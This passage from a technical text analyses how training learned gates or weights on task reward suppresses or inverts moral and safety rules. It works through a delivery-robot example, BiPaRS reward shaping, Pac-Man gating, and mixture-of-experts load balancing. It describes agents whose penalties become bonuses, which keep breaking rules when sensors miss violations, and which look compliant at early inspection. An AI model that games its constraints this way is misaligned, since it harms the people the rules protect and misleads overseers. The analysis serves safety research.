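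$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w \ge 0}\;\bigl[\,R(\pi) - w\,(v(\pi) - 0.05)\,\bigr]$$

This is a minimax problem. Training changes the policy $\pi$ to increase the quantity in the brackets, and changes $w$ to decrease it.

This enforces the limit. For a policy with a violation of 0.3, for example, the brackets contain $R - 0.25w$, which falls without bound as $w$ increases. A policy that exceeds the limit therefore can't be the best choice for $\pi$. For a policy within the limit, the violation term can only add to $R$, so the lowest value is the plain task reward, reached at $w = 0$. The best policy overall is the one that earns the most task reward without exceeding the limit.

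The update for $w$ follows from the derivative of the brackets with respect to $w$, which is $-(v - 0.05)$, or −0.25. Since $w$ has to decrease the brackets, it moves in the opposite direction to the derivative:

$$w \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; w + (v - 0.05)\bigr)$$

Each update now raises $w$ by 0.25. When the learner tuned the weight itself, the derivative was also negative, but the update lowered $w$. The direction has changed because $w$ is now updated to lower the objective that the policy is trained to raise. Subtracting the permitted level only shrinks the step from 0.3 to 0.25. If a programmer mistakenly gave $w$ to the same optimiser as the policy, $w$ would fall by 0.25 per update.

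The permitted level later lets the weight come down again. If the robot adapts fully between updates and takes the road when both routes are worth the same, $w$ reaches 3 after eight updates and the crossings stop. The violation is now 0, so $w$ falls by 0.05 to 2.95. The robot then resumes crossing, so the next update raises $w$ to 3.2, and $w$ takes five more updates to fall back to 2.95. The robot crosses during one update in six, so its average violation is $0.3/6 = 0.05$, exactly the permitted level. The weight stays close to 3, which is the reward the robot gives up by obeying the rule on each trip where the short cut is available.

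Without a permitted level, the weight can only rise. Shah (2026), in *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, tested weights of this kind on networks that simulate a fluid flowing past a cylinder. Training raised each weight to increase the total loss, so the weight on the largest weighted loss rose fastest. Shah had to cap the weights to stop them from diverging. Adding the weights to a recipe that had reproduced the flow with an average error of 4.1% made the results much worse. The runs were short and did not fully converge, but they show that reversing the sign is not enough to make training work well. *Convolution-weighting method for the physics-informed neural network* (2025) instead discourages large weights by penalising their squares. If the robot's weight were trained to increase $wv - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, it would settle at 0.3, far too low to stop the crossings.

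Even with a permitted level, convergence isn't guaranteed. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple one-variable problem on which the plain updates never settle, so they have to damp the weight's movement. On an easier problem, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values as fixed penalties and the same 20 as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the fixed penalties came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero.

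A multiplier also responds only to measured violations. If the robot's sensors missed nine crossings in ten, the measured violation would be 0.03, within the limit. The weight would then fall by 0.02 per update, and the robot would keep crossing on 30% of its trips.

If each place had its own multiplier, training would strengthen the rule where the robot would otherwise break it, instead of suppressing it there, as long as the sensors detect the violation. On a street where the robot would obey the rule anyway, the multiplier falls to 0 and the route doesn't change. At the playground, the multiplier rises until the penalty for crossing outweighs the reward. The later discussion of training designs covers how well such multipliers work on real agents.

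The table shows what happens to the delivery robot under each objective.

| Objective for the weight | Direction of the weight | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Increase $R - wv$, together with the policy | Falls by 0.3 per update | The penalty disappears, and becomes a bonus if $w$ can drop below 0 |
| Increase $(1-w)T + wM$ | Moves towards the larger score: to 0 with scores of 14 and 0.7, to 1 with 14 and 70 | The robot ignores either the rule or the job, depending on the unit |
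| Reduce $v/(2\sigma^2) + \log\sigma$ | Rises from 1 to 1.67 and stays there | A crossing costs 1.67 points and gains 3, so the robot keeps crossing |
| Reduce $R - w(v - 0.05)$, while the policy increases it | Rises by 0.25 per update until crossing stops paying, then stays near 3 | Crossings fall to 5% of trips on average |

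## What have experiments with learned weights shown?

Two published experiments come close to using task reward alone to train a gate that switches off moral rules. Hu and colleagues trained a weight on task reward alone, but the weight scaled hints on how to play and a torque limit, which are not moral rules. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a gate over something closer to a moral rule, a ban on eating ghosts in Pac-Man, but they scored the gate on obeying the ban as well as on the game.

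### A weight trained only on task reward

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise get too little feedback, a technique called reward shaping. The designer of an agent for the shooting game Doom, for example, has to choose point values for picking up objects and losing health, and no instructions say which values are right. Hu and colleagues wanted a method that uses good extra rewards and ignores bad ones. Their method, BiPaRS (pronounced "bypass"), trains the agent on

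$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $f$ is the extra reward that the designer supplies, and $z$ is a trained weight that can differ between states and actions. If $f$ is $-\lambda$ for a forbidden action and 0 for a permitted one, the formula becomes the penalty formula from the first section, with $z$ in place of the gate weight.

Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the agent plays and improves its policy on the combined reward $\tilde r$. At the upper level, the agent plays again with the new policy, and the program adjusts the weight $z$ using only the task reward $r$ from those new games.

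The difficult part is working out how a small change in the weight changes the policy. Hu and colleagues try three approximations. *Explicit mapping* feeds the weight into the policy as an extra input, so the policy can be differentiated with respect to it. *Meta-gradient learning* differentiates through the latest policy update. The third, an incremental version of meta-gradient learning, also carries forward the effects of earlier updates.

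The delivery robot shows what the meta-gradient does to a rule. Suppose the robot crosses the playground with probability $p = 0.5$, and let $f$ be −1 for crossing and 0 for the road, so that $z$ is the penalty in points. Crossing is then worth $3 - z$ points more than the road. One policy update with a step size of 1 raises the robot's score for crossing by $p(1-p)(3-z)$ and brings its probability of crossing to $p'$. A slightly larger $z$ makes $p'$ slightly smaller, and every crossing that the robot gives up loses 3 points of task reward. The derivative of task reward with respect to the weight is therefore

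$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = -3\;p(1-p)\;p'(1-p')$$

This is −0.18 at a weight of 1 and still −0.16 at a weight of 0, so the weight keeps falling past zero. Below zero, the penalty becomes a bonus for crossing, and the robot reaches the policy that earns the most task reward sooner. The weight's fall slows only when the robot crosses on nearly every trip and $p'(1-p')$ is close to 0.

The factor of 3 in this derivative is the difference in task reward between the two routes. If crossing earned less than the road, the derivative would be positive and the weight would rise. BiPaRS thus responds to the same difference in value as a gate between two policies does, but its weight can go below 0, the gate's lower limit. The weight that the learner in the previous section tuned for itself also fell below 0, but it fell regardless of how much a crossing earned.

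### A pole on a cart

The first tests use a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The agent receives −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise, so most pushes earn no feedback. Hu and colleagues added 0.1 points for each push in the direction the pole is leaning, which brings the cart back under the pole. They averaged the results over 20 runs, and every weight started at about 1.

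Training increased the weight on this helpful hint. When the agent could choose how hard to push, the average weight rose to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental version. When it could only choose between two fixed pushes, the standard algorithm without hints levelled off at about 170 steps, while agents with the hint came close to 200.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the hint, so that the agent lost 0.1 points whenever it reduced the pole's tilt. The reversed hint resembles a rule that constrains the agent almost everywhere, because it penalises the action that task reward favours. With the weight fixed at 1, an agent that corrected the tilt at every step would lose 20 points in an episode, while one that let the pole fall would lose 1 point for the fall. Agents trained with the fixed weight balanced the pole badly throughout.

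When the weight was trained on task reward instead, it turned negative. With a free choice of force, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps and the other two versions about 180, close to what the standard algorithm had reached without any hint. With two fixed pushes, both meta-gradient versions did better than the standard algorithm.

A harmful hint could improve on no hint at all because a weight of −1 turns a penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1, which is exactly the helpful hint of the first test. A rule that reliably penalises the best action for the task also identifies that action, and a negative weight lets the learner exploit this. For a moral rule, the result would be worse than suppression, because the robot would treat its list of forbidden short cuts as a list of short cuts to try. A gate weight between 0 and 1 can at worst make the system ignore its rules, so a designer who trains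 a weight on task reward should at least keep it from going below zero.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues loaded the inverted weights learned under the reversed hint, kept them fixed and trained only a new policy. The agents learned faster and better than in the first run, and ended with better policies than the standard algorithm had found without hints. Freezing a gate protects a rule only if the gate is frozen before task reward has trained it. Freezing it later preserves whatever the training has done to the rule, and carries that over to the next policy trained under the gate.

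These results are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its speed. Hu and colleagues set the weight's learning rate 50 times higher in the test with the reversed hint than in the one with the helpful hint, because they knew the reversed hint was harmful and wanted the weight to move quickly away from 1. A designer who expected a rule to be useful might choose the lower rate, and the weight could then stay positive for much longer.

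In both tests, the hint's quality was the same in every state, and the learned weights varied only slightly from state to state. The weights had to vary more in the test mentioned earlier, where the hint was good when the pole leaned right and bad when it leaned left. Hu and colleagues plotted the weights that explicit mapping learned in that test across 100 states, varying the cart's position and the pole's angle while holding both speeds constant.

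The weight changed considerably with the angle, as it should have, but it also changed with the cart's position, which had no bearing on whether the hint was good. So training on task reward can make a weight depend on the state, but the learned pattern need not match where the hint is good and where it is bad. A trained gate over moral rules might likewise lower a rule's weight in some states where following the rule would not reduce the task reward.

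### A torque limit

The next tests involve a limit that other researchers had used for safety. In five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, the agent controls a robot made of several joints and decides at each step how much torque, or turning force, to apply to each joint. The extra reward is

$$f(s,a) = k\,(0.25 - \text{average torque})$$

where the constant $k$ brings the term to the same scale as the task reward. The agent gains points when its average torque is below 0.25 and loses points when it is above. Hu and colleagues took the term from earlier work on training agents under constraints. They note its origin as a safety constraint, but write that they only care whether their method increases the "true" reward, by which they mean the task reward.

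For the Hopper robot $k$ is 16, so at a weight of 1 the agent loses 4 points per step for an average torque of 0.5. The weight could range from −1 to 1, so training could also turn this penalty into a bonus of 4 points.

Averaged over 10 runs, agents trained with BiPaRS raised their torque in the Hopper and Walker2d tasks. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, BiPaRS only slowed the decline in torque. All three versions of BiPaRS earned more task reward in Hopper than the methods they were compared with, including one that trains a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. The multiplier method is meant to give up task reward where the limit requires it, so its lower reward in Hopper does not show that it enforces limits poorly.

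With both meta-gradient versions, torque in Hopper first fell and then rose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the algorithms reduced torque until it became clear that low torque did not increase task reward. The pattern fits a weight that starts at 1 and later declines. It also shows that testing such a system early could mislead, because an inspector who looked during the first phase would have seen torque falling towards the limit.

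For these tasks, Hu and colleagues recorded the reward and the torque but not the weights. The rise in torque could therefore come from a weight near 0, which would make the limit ineffective, or from a negative weight, which would reward the agent for exceeding it. A gate between 0 and 1 can't produce a negative weight, so only the first is possible for it.

### Why the shaping literature counts this as a success

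Hu and colleagues present all this as a benefit. The method spares engineers from tuning rewards by hand, and the researchers suggest that designers can read the learned weights as a sign of how good their rewards were. They also propose a general principle of removing human error when turning rules into numbers.

This makes sense for a hint, because its only purpose is to help with the task. A moral rule has a different purpose. If training gave the playground rule a negative weight, a designer would learn that the rule slows deliveries, but not whether it makes children safer. A torque limit falls between the two. In a simulator it protects nothing, and an engineer may be right to drop it, but on a real robot it might keep a motor from burning out or an arm from hurting someone. The algorithm treats these cases identically because it only receives information about how the limit affects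 task reward.

An older method prevents extra rewards from harming the task at all. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the proof that a fixed potential leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the playground has a potential of −50 and every other place has a potential of 0. The robot loses 50 points when it enters the playground and gets them back when it leaves, so crossing is still worth 3 points more than the road. The same guarantee makes the method useless for enforcing a moral rule that binds, because such a rule is supposed to change which policy the robot follows.

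BiPaRS has no guarantee of this kind. Bahrpeyma places it in a group of methods that adjust the extra reward according to measured performance, and finds none in the review that also has an exact proof that the best policy stays unchanged. (The two properties are compatible, and the review may have missed a method that has both.) Later methods in the group let training change more than a single weight. Gupta and colleagues, in Bahrpeyma's account, extended the training from the weights to the reward function itself, which combines the designer's heuristics with the task reward. Ma and colleagues trained a second agent to give the first agent extra rewards that improve its task return. If one of the designer's heuristics were a moral penalty, training on task reward could weaken it for the same reason as before, and in more ways.

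The missing experiment would not be hard to build. Hu and colleagues mention Wu and Lin's ethics shaping as a related approach. A researcher could replace its constants with a BiPaRS weight and arrange the room with the milk so that every shortest route crosses a quiet baby. The derivation predicts that the weight would then fall.

### Two policies for Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues built two policies before training a gate over the one that avoids eating ghosts. The reward policy learned from the game's score alone and averaged 1,675.86 points over 100 games. The constraint policy learned to avoid ghosts from demonstrations. It averaged 1,268.52 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

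Ideally people would have supplied the demonstrations, but Noothigattu and colleagues generated them. They trained a player with an added penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, and made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 of its games, they inferred a reward function that would explain its behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred function assigns a weight to each of four events. After rescaling to match the overall size of the game's own points, the weights are roughly as follows:

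| Event | Points in the game | Inferred weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +3 |
| Winning the game | +500 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −930 |
| Losing the game | −500 | −225 |

The constraint policy was trained on the right-hand column. The penalty for eating a ghost makes up about three quarters of the column's total size, but the policy also has small incentives to eat dots and win, and a larger one to stay alive.

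The gate is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that looks at a description of the situation, picks one of several options and learns from the reward that follows. Its options are the two policies, and its description of the situation consists of a constant and the distance to the nearest edible ghost. At each step it draws plausible values for the two policies from its current estimates and hands control to the policy with the higher value. The reward for that choice is

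$$\lambda\,\bigl[r_C + \gamma V_C(s')\bigr] + (1-\lambda)\,\bigl[r_R + \gamma V_R(s')\bigr]$$

where $r_R$ is the game's reward for the step, $r_C$ is the inferred reward, and $V_R(s')$ and $V_C(s')$ estimate what the reward policy and the constraint policy would go on to earn, each by its own standard. The designer picks $\lambda$, which is the constraint's share of the gate's training signal. (It is a different quantity from the penalty weight in the earlier formula, which used the same letter.)

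With $\lambda = 0$ the gate trains on task reward alone, and Noothigattu and colleagues state that it would always choose the reward policy. This follows because the reward policy picks the action with the highest estimate of $r_R + \gamma V_R(s')$, so the constraint policy's action can score at most as high. The constraint policy would lose control in every state where the two disagree, including those in which no ghost is edible. The $\lambda = 0$ case therefore doesn't isolate rule suppression, because the gate would reject any second policy, moral or not, that was no better at the game.

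### The tipping point

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the gate for 100 games at each of many values of $\lambda$ and then tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts at every value up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The two policies, the gate's inputs and the game were the same throughout, so the change in behaviour came from how the designers scored the gate.

The weights in the table allow a rough prediction of where the change should occur. If only the reward for the bite itself counted, eating a ghost would be worth

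$$200(1-\lambda) - 930\lambda$$

which is zero at $\lambda = 200/1130$, or about 0.18. The agent should stop eating ghosts above that value, but it continued until at least 0.215.

Dividing the expression by $1-\lambda$ gives the price of a ghost in game points, $930\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. At 0.215 the price is about 255 points, and at 0.22 about 262. A designer who knew that a ghost earns 200 points might have set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which charges about 233 points per ghost, and expected the agent to leave ghosts alone. The agent would have gone on eating them. (The discussion of reward hacking returns to penalty thresholds, for language-model agents.)

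The two numbers need not match, because the gate's training signal also includes the values of the next state. When Pac-Man steps towards an edible ghost, $V_R$ rises in anticipation of the 200 points. $V_C$ hardly changes, because it is estimated as if the constraint policy will play from then on and turn away. The approach therefore raises the game's side of the signal with little or no penalty on the other side, and the full penalty comes only when Pac-Man eats the ghost. The gate also has very coarse inputs. It fits a linear function of distance for each policy, so the estimates for the approach affect its choice when Pac-Man is about to eat the ghost.

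Both effects could move the tipping point above 0.18, but this explanation is a conjecture, because Noothigattu and colleagues do not analyse the difference. Whatever the cause, a penalty larger than the immediate gain from a violation does not always keep a rule in force.

The change is sharp because the gate selects whichever policy has the higher estimated value, and a small change in $\lambda$ can reverse their order. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, the forbidden action earned 10 points and the permitted one 6, so the gate weight rose or fell depending on whether the penalty exceeded 4 points. A designer who raises $\lambda$ in small steps may see no improvement for a long time and then an almost complete one.

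### A gate that uses the rule only where it matters

At moderate values of $\lambda$, the gate learned to use the constraint policy whenever at least one ghost was edible and the reward policy at all other times. The published video, made with $\lambda = 0.4$, shows Pac-Man following the reward policy until he eats a capsule, switching to the constraint policy until the ghosts recover, and then switching back.

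This is the reverse of rule suppression, because the constraint policy has full control in the states where the ban can apply and none elsewhere. A maze has two capsules, each of which makes the ghosts edible for 40 frames, so the constraint policy can be in control for at most 80 frames of a game. An auditor who saw only the average gate weight could conclude that the agent largely ignores the ban, even though it eats almost no ghosts. The delivery robot had the opposite problem, since its high average weight of 0.975 could hide violations of its rule.

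The pattern depended on the gate's inputs. One of the two was the distance to the nearest edible ghost, which directly shows when the ban can matter. Noothigattu and colleagues say they kept the inputs this simple to demonstrate the switching. The gate could not have learned to switch this way if its inputs had not distinguished edible ghosts from dangerous ones. The rule was also easy to score, because the number of ghosts eaten was one of the four features in the inferred reward function. A rule against frightening children would be much harder to score this way.

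Noothigattu and colleagues chose each value of $\lambda$ by hand and suggest that future work could learn it from demonstrations, which would add information about how people weigh scoring points against not eating ghosts. Training $\lambda$ on the game's score would instead move it below the tipping point, because the agent scores more by eating ghosts.

### Is the constraint policy a moral policy?

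Knoks and Slavkovik argue that neither policy gives a principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral. In their analysis, a system's behaviour is morally right or wrong only in relation to a separate reward function that represents morality. The reward policy maximises the game's score, which they compare to self-interest. The constraint policy maximises a mixture of game rewards and intended moral penalties, which represents neither self-interest nor morality.

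The inferred weights support the description, since the constraint policy's reward includes 225 points for not dying and 53 for winning, neither of which concerns sparing ghosts. A gate trained on that reward might favour the constraint policy because that policy is better at staying alive. So a rise in the gate weight wouldn't by itself show that the gate had learned to respect the ban.

The objection doesn't undermine the tipping point, because the number of ghosts eaten measures compliance with the ban whatever the policy is called, and that number collapsed when the constraint's share rose by half a percentage point. The mixture also gives the constraint policy something useful to do while it is in control. A policy trained only to avoid eating ghosts would have no reason to eat dots and could satisfy its reward by standing in a corner. It would need a gate that selected it only when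 a ghost was edible, and even then it might just wait until the ghosts recovered.

### What a gate over an explicit rule would have to learn

Later work on the same ban replaced the demonstrations with explicit rules. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gave Pac-Man a general duty of benevolence. Under the accompanying definitions, eating a blue (edible) ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, determines whether an action is forbidden in the current state. The rules and prover together form a full rule module. No learned gate controls it, but the results can be used to calculate what a gate trained on the game's score would learn.

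The game has a board of 5 by 3 squares, one ghost and 11 food pellets. Neufeld used the rule module as a filter that removes forbidden actions while the agent plays. Neufeld also used it to penalize violations during training, so that the agent learns to balance the score against the rule. For the penalties, Neufeld tried both a weighted sum of the two objectives and a strict priority for the rule, which produced identical results. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

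| Agent trained on | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Score only | On | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Score and rule | Off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Score and rule | On | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

A hypothetical gate could decide before each game whether to switch the filter on, and learn from the average score. For the agent trained on score only, the filter lowers the score by 416 points, so the gate would learn to leave it off and the agent would eat a ghost in most games. For the agent trained on score and rule, the filter raises the score by 14 points, so the average score would slightly favor keeping it on. Scores differ by about 1,000 points between a win and a loss, however, so a 14-point difference over 1,000 games could easily be chance. The two cases use the same rule and filter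 and differ only in how the learned module was trained.

The loss of 416 points therefore overstates how much the rule itself lowers the score. An agent that has learned to obey the ban scores about as well with the filter on as an unrestricted agent does without it. Neufeld explains the difference with the example of a car that meets a private road. If the car detects the ban only at the entrance, it has to turn back, whereas a car that had planned with the rule from the start would have taken another route. A filter added after training interrupts plans that the agent made without it. A gate that compares scores cannot separate the points lost to these interruptions from the points lost to the rule, and it would drop the filter for both reasons.

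A gate that switched the filter on or off at every step, rather than once per game, could still undo part of the benefit. With the filter off, even the agent trained on both score and the rule ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Each ghost earned 200 points, so a gate with precise enough inputs could learn to keep the filter on for most of the game and switch it off just before the agent ate one.

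## Is this the same failure as routing collapse in mixture-of-experts models?

Many large language models contain learned gates that are unrelated to moral rules. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers hold a set of sub-networks (the experts), and a small trained network, the router, picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces gates over specialised networks back to 1991. The sparse version that language models use comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which describes layers with up to thousands of experts, only a few of which run for each input.

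Rule suppression is a different failure from routing collapse, in which a mixture-of-experts router sends nearly everything to the same few experts. In both cases, a gate trained on one objective stops using one of its modules. Collapse happens because some experts get more training than others, whereas a gate suppresses a rule because the rule conflicts with the reward, so the usual fix for collapse does not help with suppression.

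### How a small lead becomes a collapse

*Robust Experts* (2025) describes how routing collapse develops. A network's weights start at random, so the router scores some experts higher than others even before training. Those experts process more tokens and receive larger training signals, while some of the others may process no tokens and so learn nothing. As the busy experts improve, the router does better by choosing them, and their scores rise further.

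An expert that the router rarely picks can receive far fewer updates than one it picks often. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected number of updates to an expert is the number of training steps times the probability that the router picks it. Over 10,000 steps, an expert with a 30% probability receives about 3,000 updates, and one with a 0.1% probability receives about 10.

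In an invented example, a layer has two equally good experts, and a softmax over their scores sets each one's share of the tokens. By chance, the first expert starts with 51%. In every round, each expert's score rises by its share of the tokens, because training on those tokens improves it. The first expert's share grows to 58% after 5 rounds, 89% after 10 and 99% after 13. If the second expert had started with 51%, it would have taken over in the same way.

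*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) analyses a two-expert router of this general kind. Softmax routing and positive feedback are enough for the router to have more than one stable outcome and to shift abruptly to an uneven load.

Rule suppression doesn't depend on luck in this way. In the earlier worked example, giving the rule module a higher starting weight only delayed its decline. The gate would have dropped the rule even if both modules had been perfectly skilled, because the forbidden action brought more reward. Suppression also affects only the rule module, whereas routing collapse can leave any expert little used, on any kind of input. If the gate can detect binding states, it suppresses the rule only in those states.

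The two failures also have different effects on performance. In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small language models with four experts per layer. Without a balancing term, the routers neglected some experts in the early and late layers. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.674, compared with 10.667 with the balancing term. They ran each version only once, so such a small difference is little evidence of a real effect.

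Rarely used experts can still matter. When He and colleagues deleted the least used experts from two larger models, performance dropped by more than 10%, even with the most used 75% kept. This is compatible with the result from Fan and colleagues because their routers had probably neglected the unused experts from early in training, so the model stored little in them, whereas He and colleagues removed experts that a finished model relied on.

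A moral rule that constrains one decision in forty is seldom decisive, but it matters when it is. Its loss would also be harder to notice than routing collapse, because suppressing the rule raises the task score, while collapse lowers the score or leaves it about the same.

### Why practice can't save a rule module

A neglected expert can sometimes recover. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) studies when this happens in a simplified model. Each expert outputs a list of numbers, the router mixes the outputs in proportion to its probabilities, and training reduces the squared distance between the mixture and a target.

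The first case in the analysis is a router trained with fixed experts. Once the loss falls below a certain level, the router's probability goes to zero for every expert outside the best possible mixture. When the experts also train, however slowly, every expert ends with a probability above zero, because the experts' outputs move towards the target until shifting probability between them no longer reduces the loss. If the experts learn slowly, the router can still look collapsed for a long time, because at first it behaves almost exactly as it would with fixed experts.

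A hand-written rule module is a fixed expert. Suppose it outputs the road, coded as 0, while the other expert outputs the playground, coded as 1, and the gate gives the rule module weight $g$. The mixture's output is then $1-g$. If the target is 1 because the playground route earns more, the squared error is $g^2$, and training sends $g$ to 0.

Making the rule module trainable would not preserve the rule. Training would move the module's output from 0 towards 1, so the module would keep some of its weight only by coming to recommend the playground. An ordinary expert regains inputs by getting better at the task, and it doesn't matter if its behaviour changes in the process, but a rule module can get better at the task in a binding state only by ceasing to apply the rule.

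Another remedy for starved experts has the same limit. He et al. keep a few experts active for every token so that these always receive a training signal. This helps experts that can learn from the signal, which a hand-written rule can't. The router also still weights these experts token by token, so a rule that is always active may have little influence.

Xu and colleagues also calculate how long a neglected expert takes to recover once conditions favour it. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting probability, so an expert at 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one at 1%. The gate in the worked example showed the same pattern when the designers changed the reward. The two failures are alike in this respect because both involve a softmax whose small probabilities change slowly.

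### How engineers balance the load

The standard remedy for collapse adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the mean probability that the router gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts each receive a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the sum is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{16}$, so the penalty is $\alpha$. If one expert receives all of both, the penalty is $4\alpha$. The shares are computed from counts, which have no useful gradient, so the training signal passes through the probabilities. This signal lowers an expert's probability most strongly when that expert already has a large share of the tokens.

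A newer method leaves the loss alone. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which the program adds to its score when selecting experts. After each batch, the program updates the bias:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\text{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

The bias rises in fixed steps of $\gamma$ while the expert receives less than an equal share of tokens, and falls in steps of the same size while it receives more. This is similar to the Lagrange multiplier that rose while the delivery robot broke its rule too often, but here the target is a share of tokens.

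Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, compared the two methods in a language model with a billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, 6 of which process each token. The router stores a vector for each expert, and a token scores highly for that expert when it points in the same direction as the vector. When only the task loss trains the router, each token changes only the vectors of the experts that process it, so each vector becomes a record of the tokens its expert has processed. The balancing loss changes every vector on every token, which pulls them all the same way.

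Ahrac and colleagues trained both versions on about 50 billion tokens from the same starting point. They then measured the average cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the three layers they examined, it was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias method, so similarity was nearly three times as high on average with the loss. The run with the balancing loss also included a second penalty, the z-loss, which Li describes as a separate mechanism that limits the size of the scores. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two penalties, although the gradient argument predicts that the balancing loss would make the directions more similar.

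If the same blurring occurred in a gate over moral rules, the gate would separate states where the rule binds from harmless ones less reliably. A balancing loss might then reduce the rule's weight both at playgrounds and on ordinary streets, although a router with 64 experts is weak evidence about a gate with two modules.

### Why an equal share doesn't protect the rule

Suppose that a designer adds load balancing to a gate over a rule module and a learned module, so that each should decide half of all cases. The rule binds in 10% of states. The gate can let the rule module decide 56% of the harmless cases and none of the binding ones:

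$$0.9 \times 0.556 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.5$$

The rule module receives its half of the cases, but the system still breaks the rule every time following it would require a different action. In the harmless states both modules choose the same action, so sending those cases to the rule module loses no reward and doesn't change what the system does.

The table applies the balancing formula to four gates, using the worked example's payoffs (10 points for the forbidden action and 6 for the permitted one). It shows the balancing term before multiplication by $\alpha$.

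| Weight in harmless states | Weight in binding states | Rule module's share | Balancing term | Average reward in binding states | Rule broken when it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.64 | 6.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 0.444 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.0 | Never |
| 0.556 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.0 | Always |

The balancing term is at its minimum of 1 both for a gate that always applies the moral rules and for one that never does. Training therefore selects between them on task reward alone, which is higher for the gate that never applies the rules. Increasing $\alpha$ doesn't change this, because the penalty is the same for both gates.

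Balancing may even speed up the fall in the rule module's weight. If the gate starts by giving the module a weight of 0.9 in every state, the module gets more than half of the cases, so the balancing penalty pushes its weight down everywhere, including in states where the rule binds. Once the module's share drops below half, the penalty pushes its weight up again, but increases in harmless states alone can be enough to restore the balance.

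The bias method has the same weakness. The program adds the same bias to the rule module's score in every state, so raising the bias first changes the outcome where the two scores are closest. If the scores follow task value, those are the harmless states, where the modules are tied. The rule module would fill its quota there before the bias was large enough to outweigh a 4-point loss.

A strict quota is no better. Li describes a method called BASE Layers, which allocates inputs to maximize the total score while giving every expert exactly its share. If the scores were task values, the rule module would get the cases where following the rule loses the least task value, and in a binding state following it always loses some.

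A quota forces the rule into use in binding states only if it exceeds the share of harmless states. If 10% of states were binding, a rule module that had to decide 95% of all states would have to decide at least half of the binding ones. If only 1% were binding, the quota would have to be 99.5% to guarantee the same share.

Requiring a gate to use its policies equally can also harm a gate that works. The Pac-Man gate of Noothigattu and colleagues gave its constraint policy control only while a ghost was edible, and the agent ate almost no ghosts. Requiring equal use would have given that policy control of many more frames, in which the ban on eating ghosts could not apply and the other policy played better.

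The weakness comes from measuring use in total rather than case by case. Xu and colleagues make the same observation about language models, where a router can concentrate each input on one expert while the overall loads stay balanced. This is harmless if the aim is to keep every expert in use, but for a moral rule it matters which cases the rule decides.

### Routers that collapse to the cheapest option

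Some routers choose between options that use different amounts of computation or memory, which can give them an incentive to collapse. *TriRoute* (Balashov and Ponomarova, 2026) trains a controller that makes three decisions for every token in every layer of a language model. It chooses how much of the preceding text the token can attend to (all of it, a nearby window or nothing), which experts process the token, and how precisely the model stores it for later use, from 2 to 16 bits. Training rewards accurate prediction of text but also limits average computation and memory use. When the controller exceeds the budget for a resource, a Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty for using it.

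Balashov and Ponomarova describe a chain of failures under ordinary load balancing. Early in training, the attention router learns to skip almost everything, because skipping saves computation. The tokens then reach the expert router nearly alike, so it can't distinguish them and sends them all to one expert. The router for memory precision settles on the lowest setting. Pressure from the budget doesn't get the model out of this poor state.

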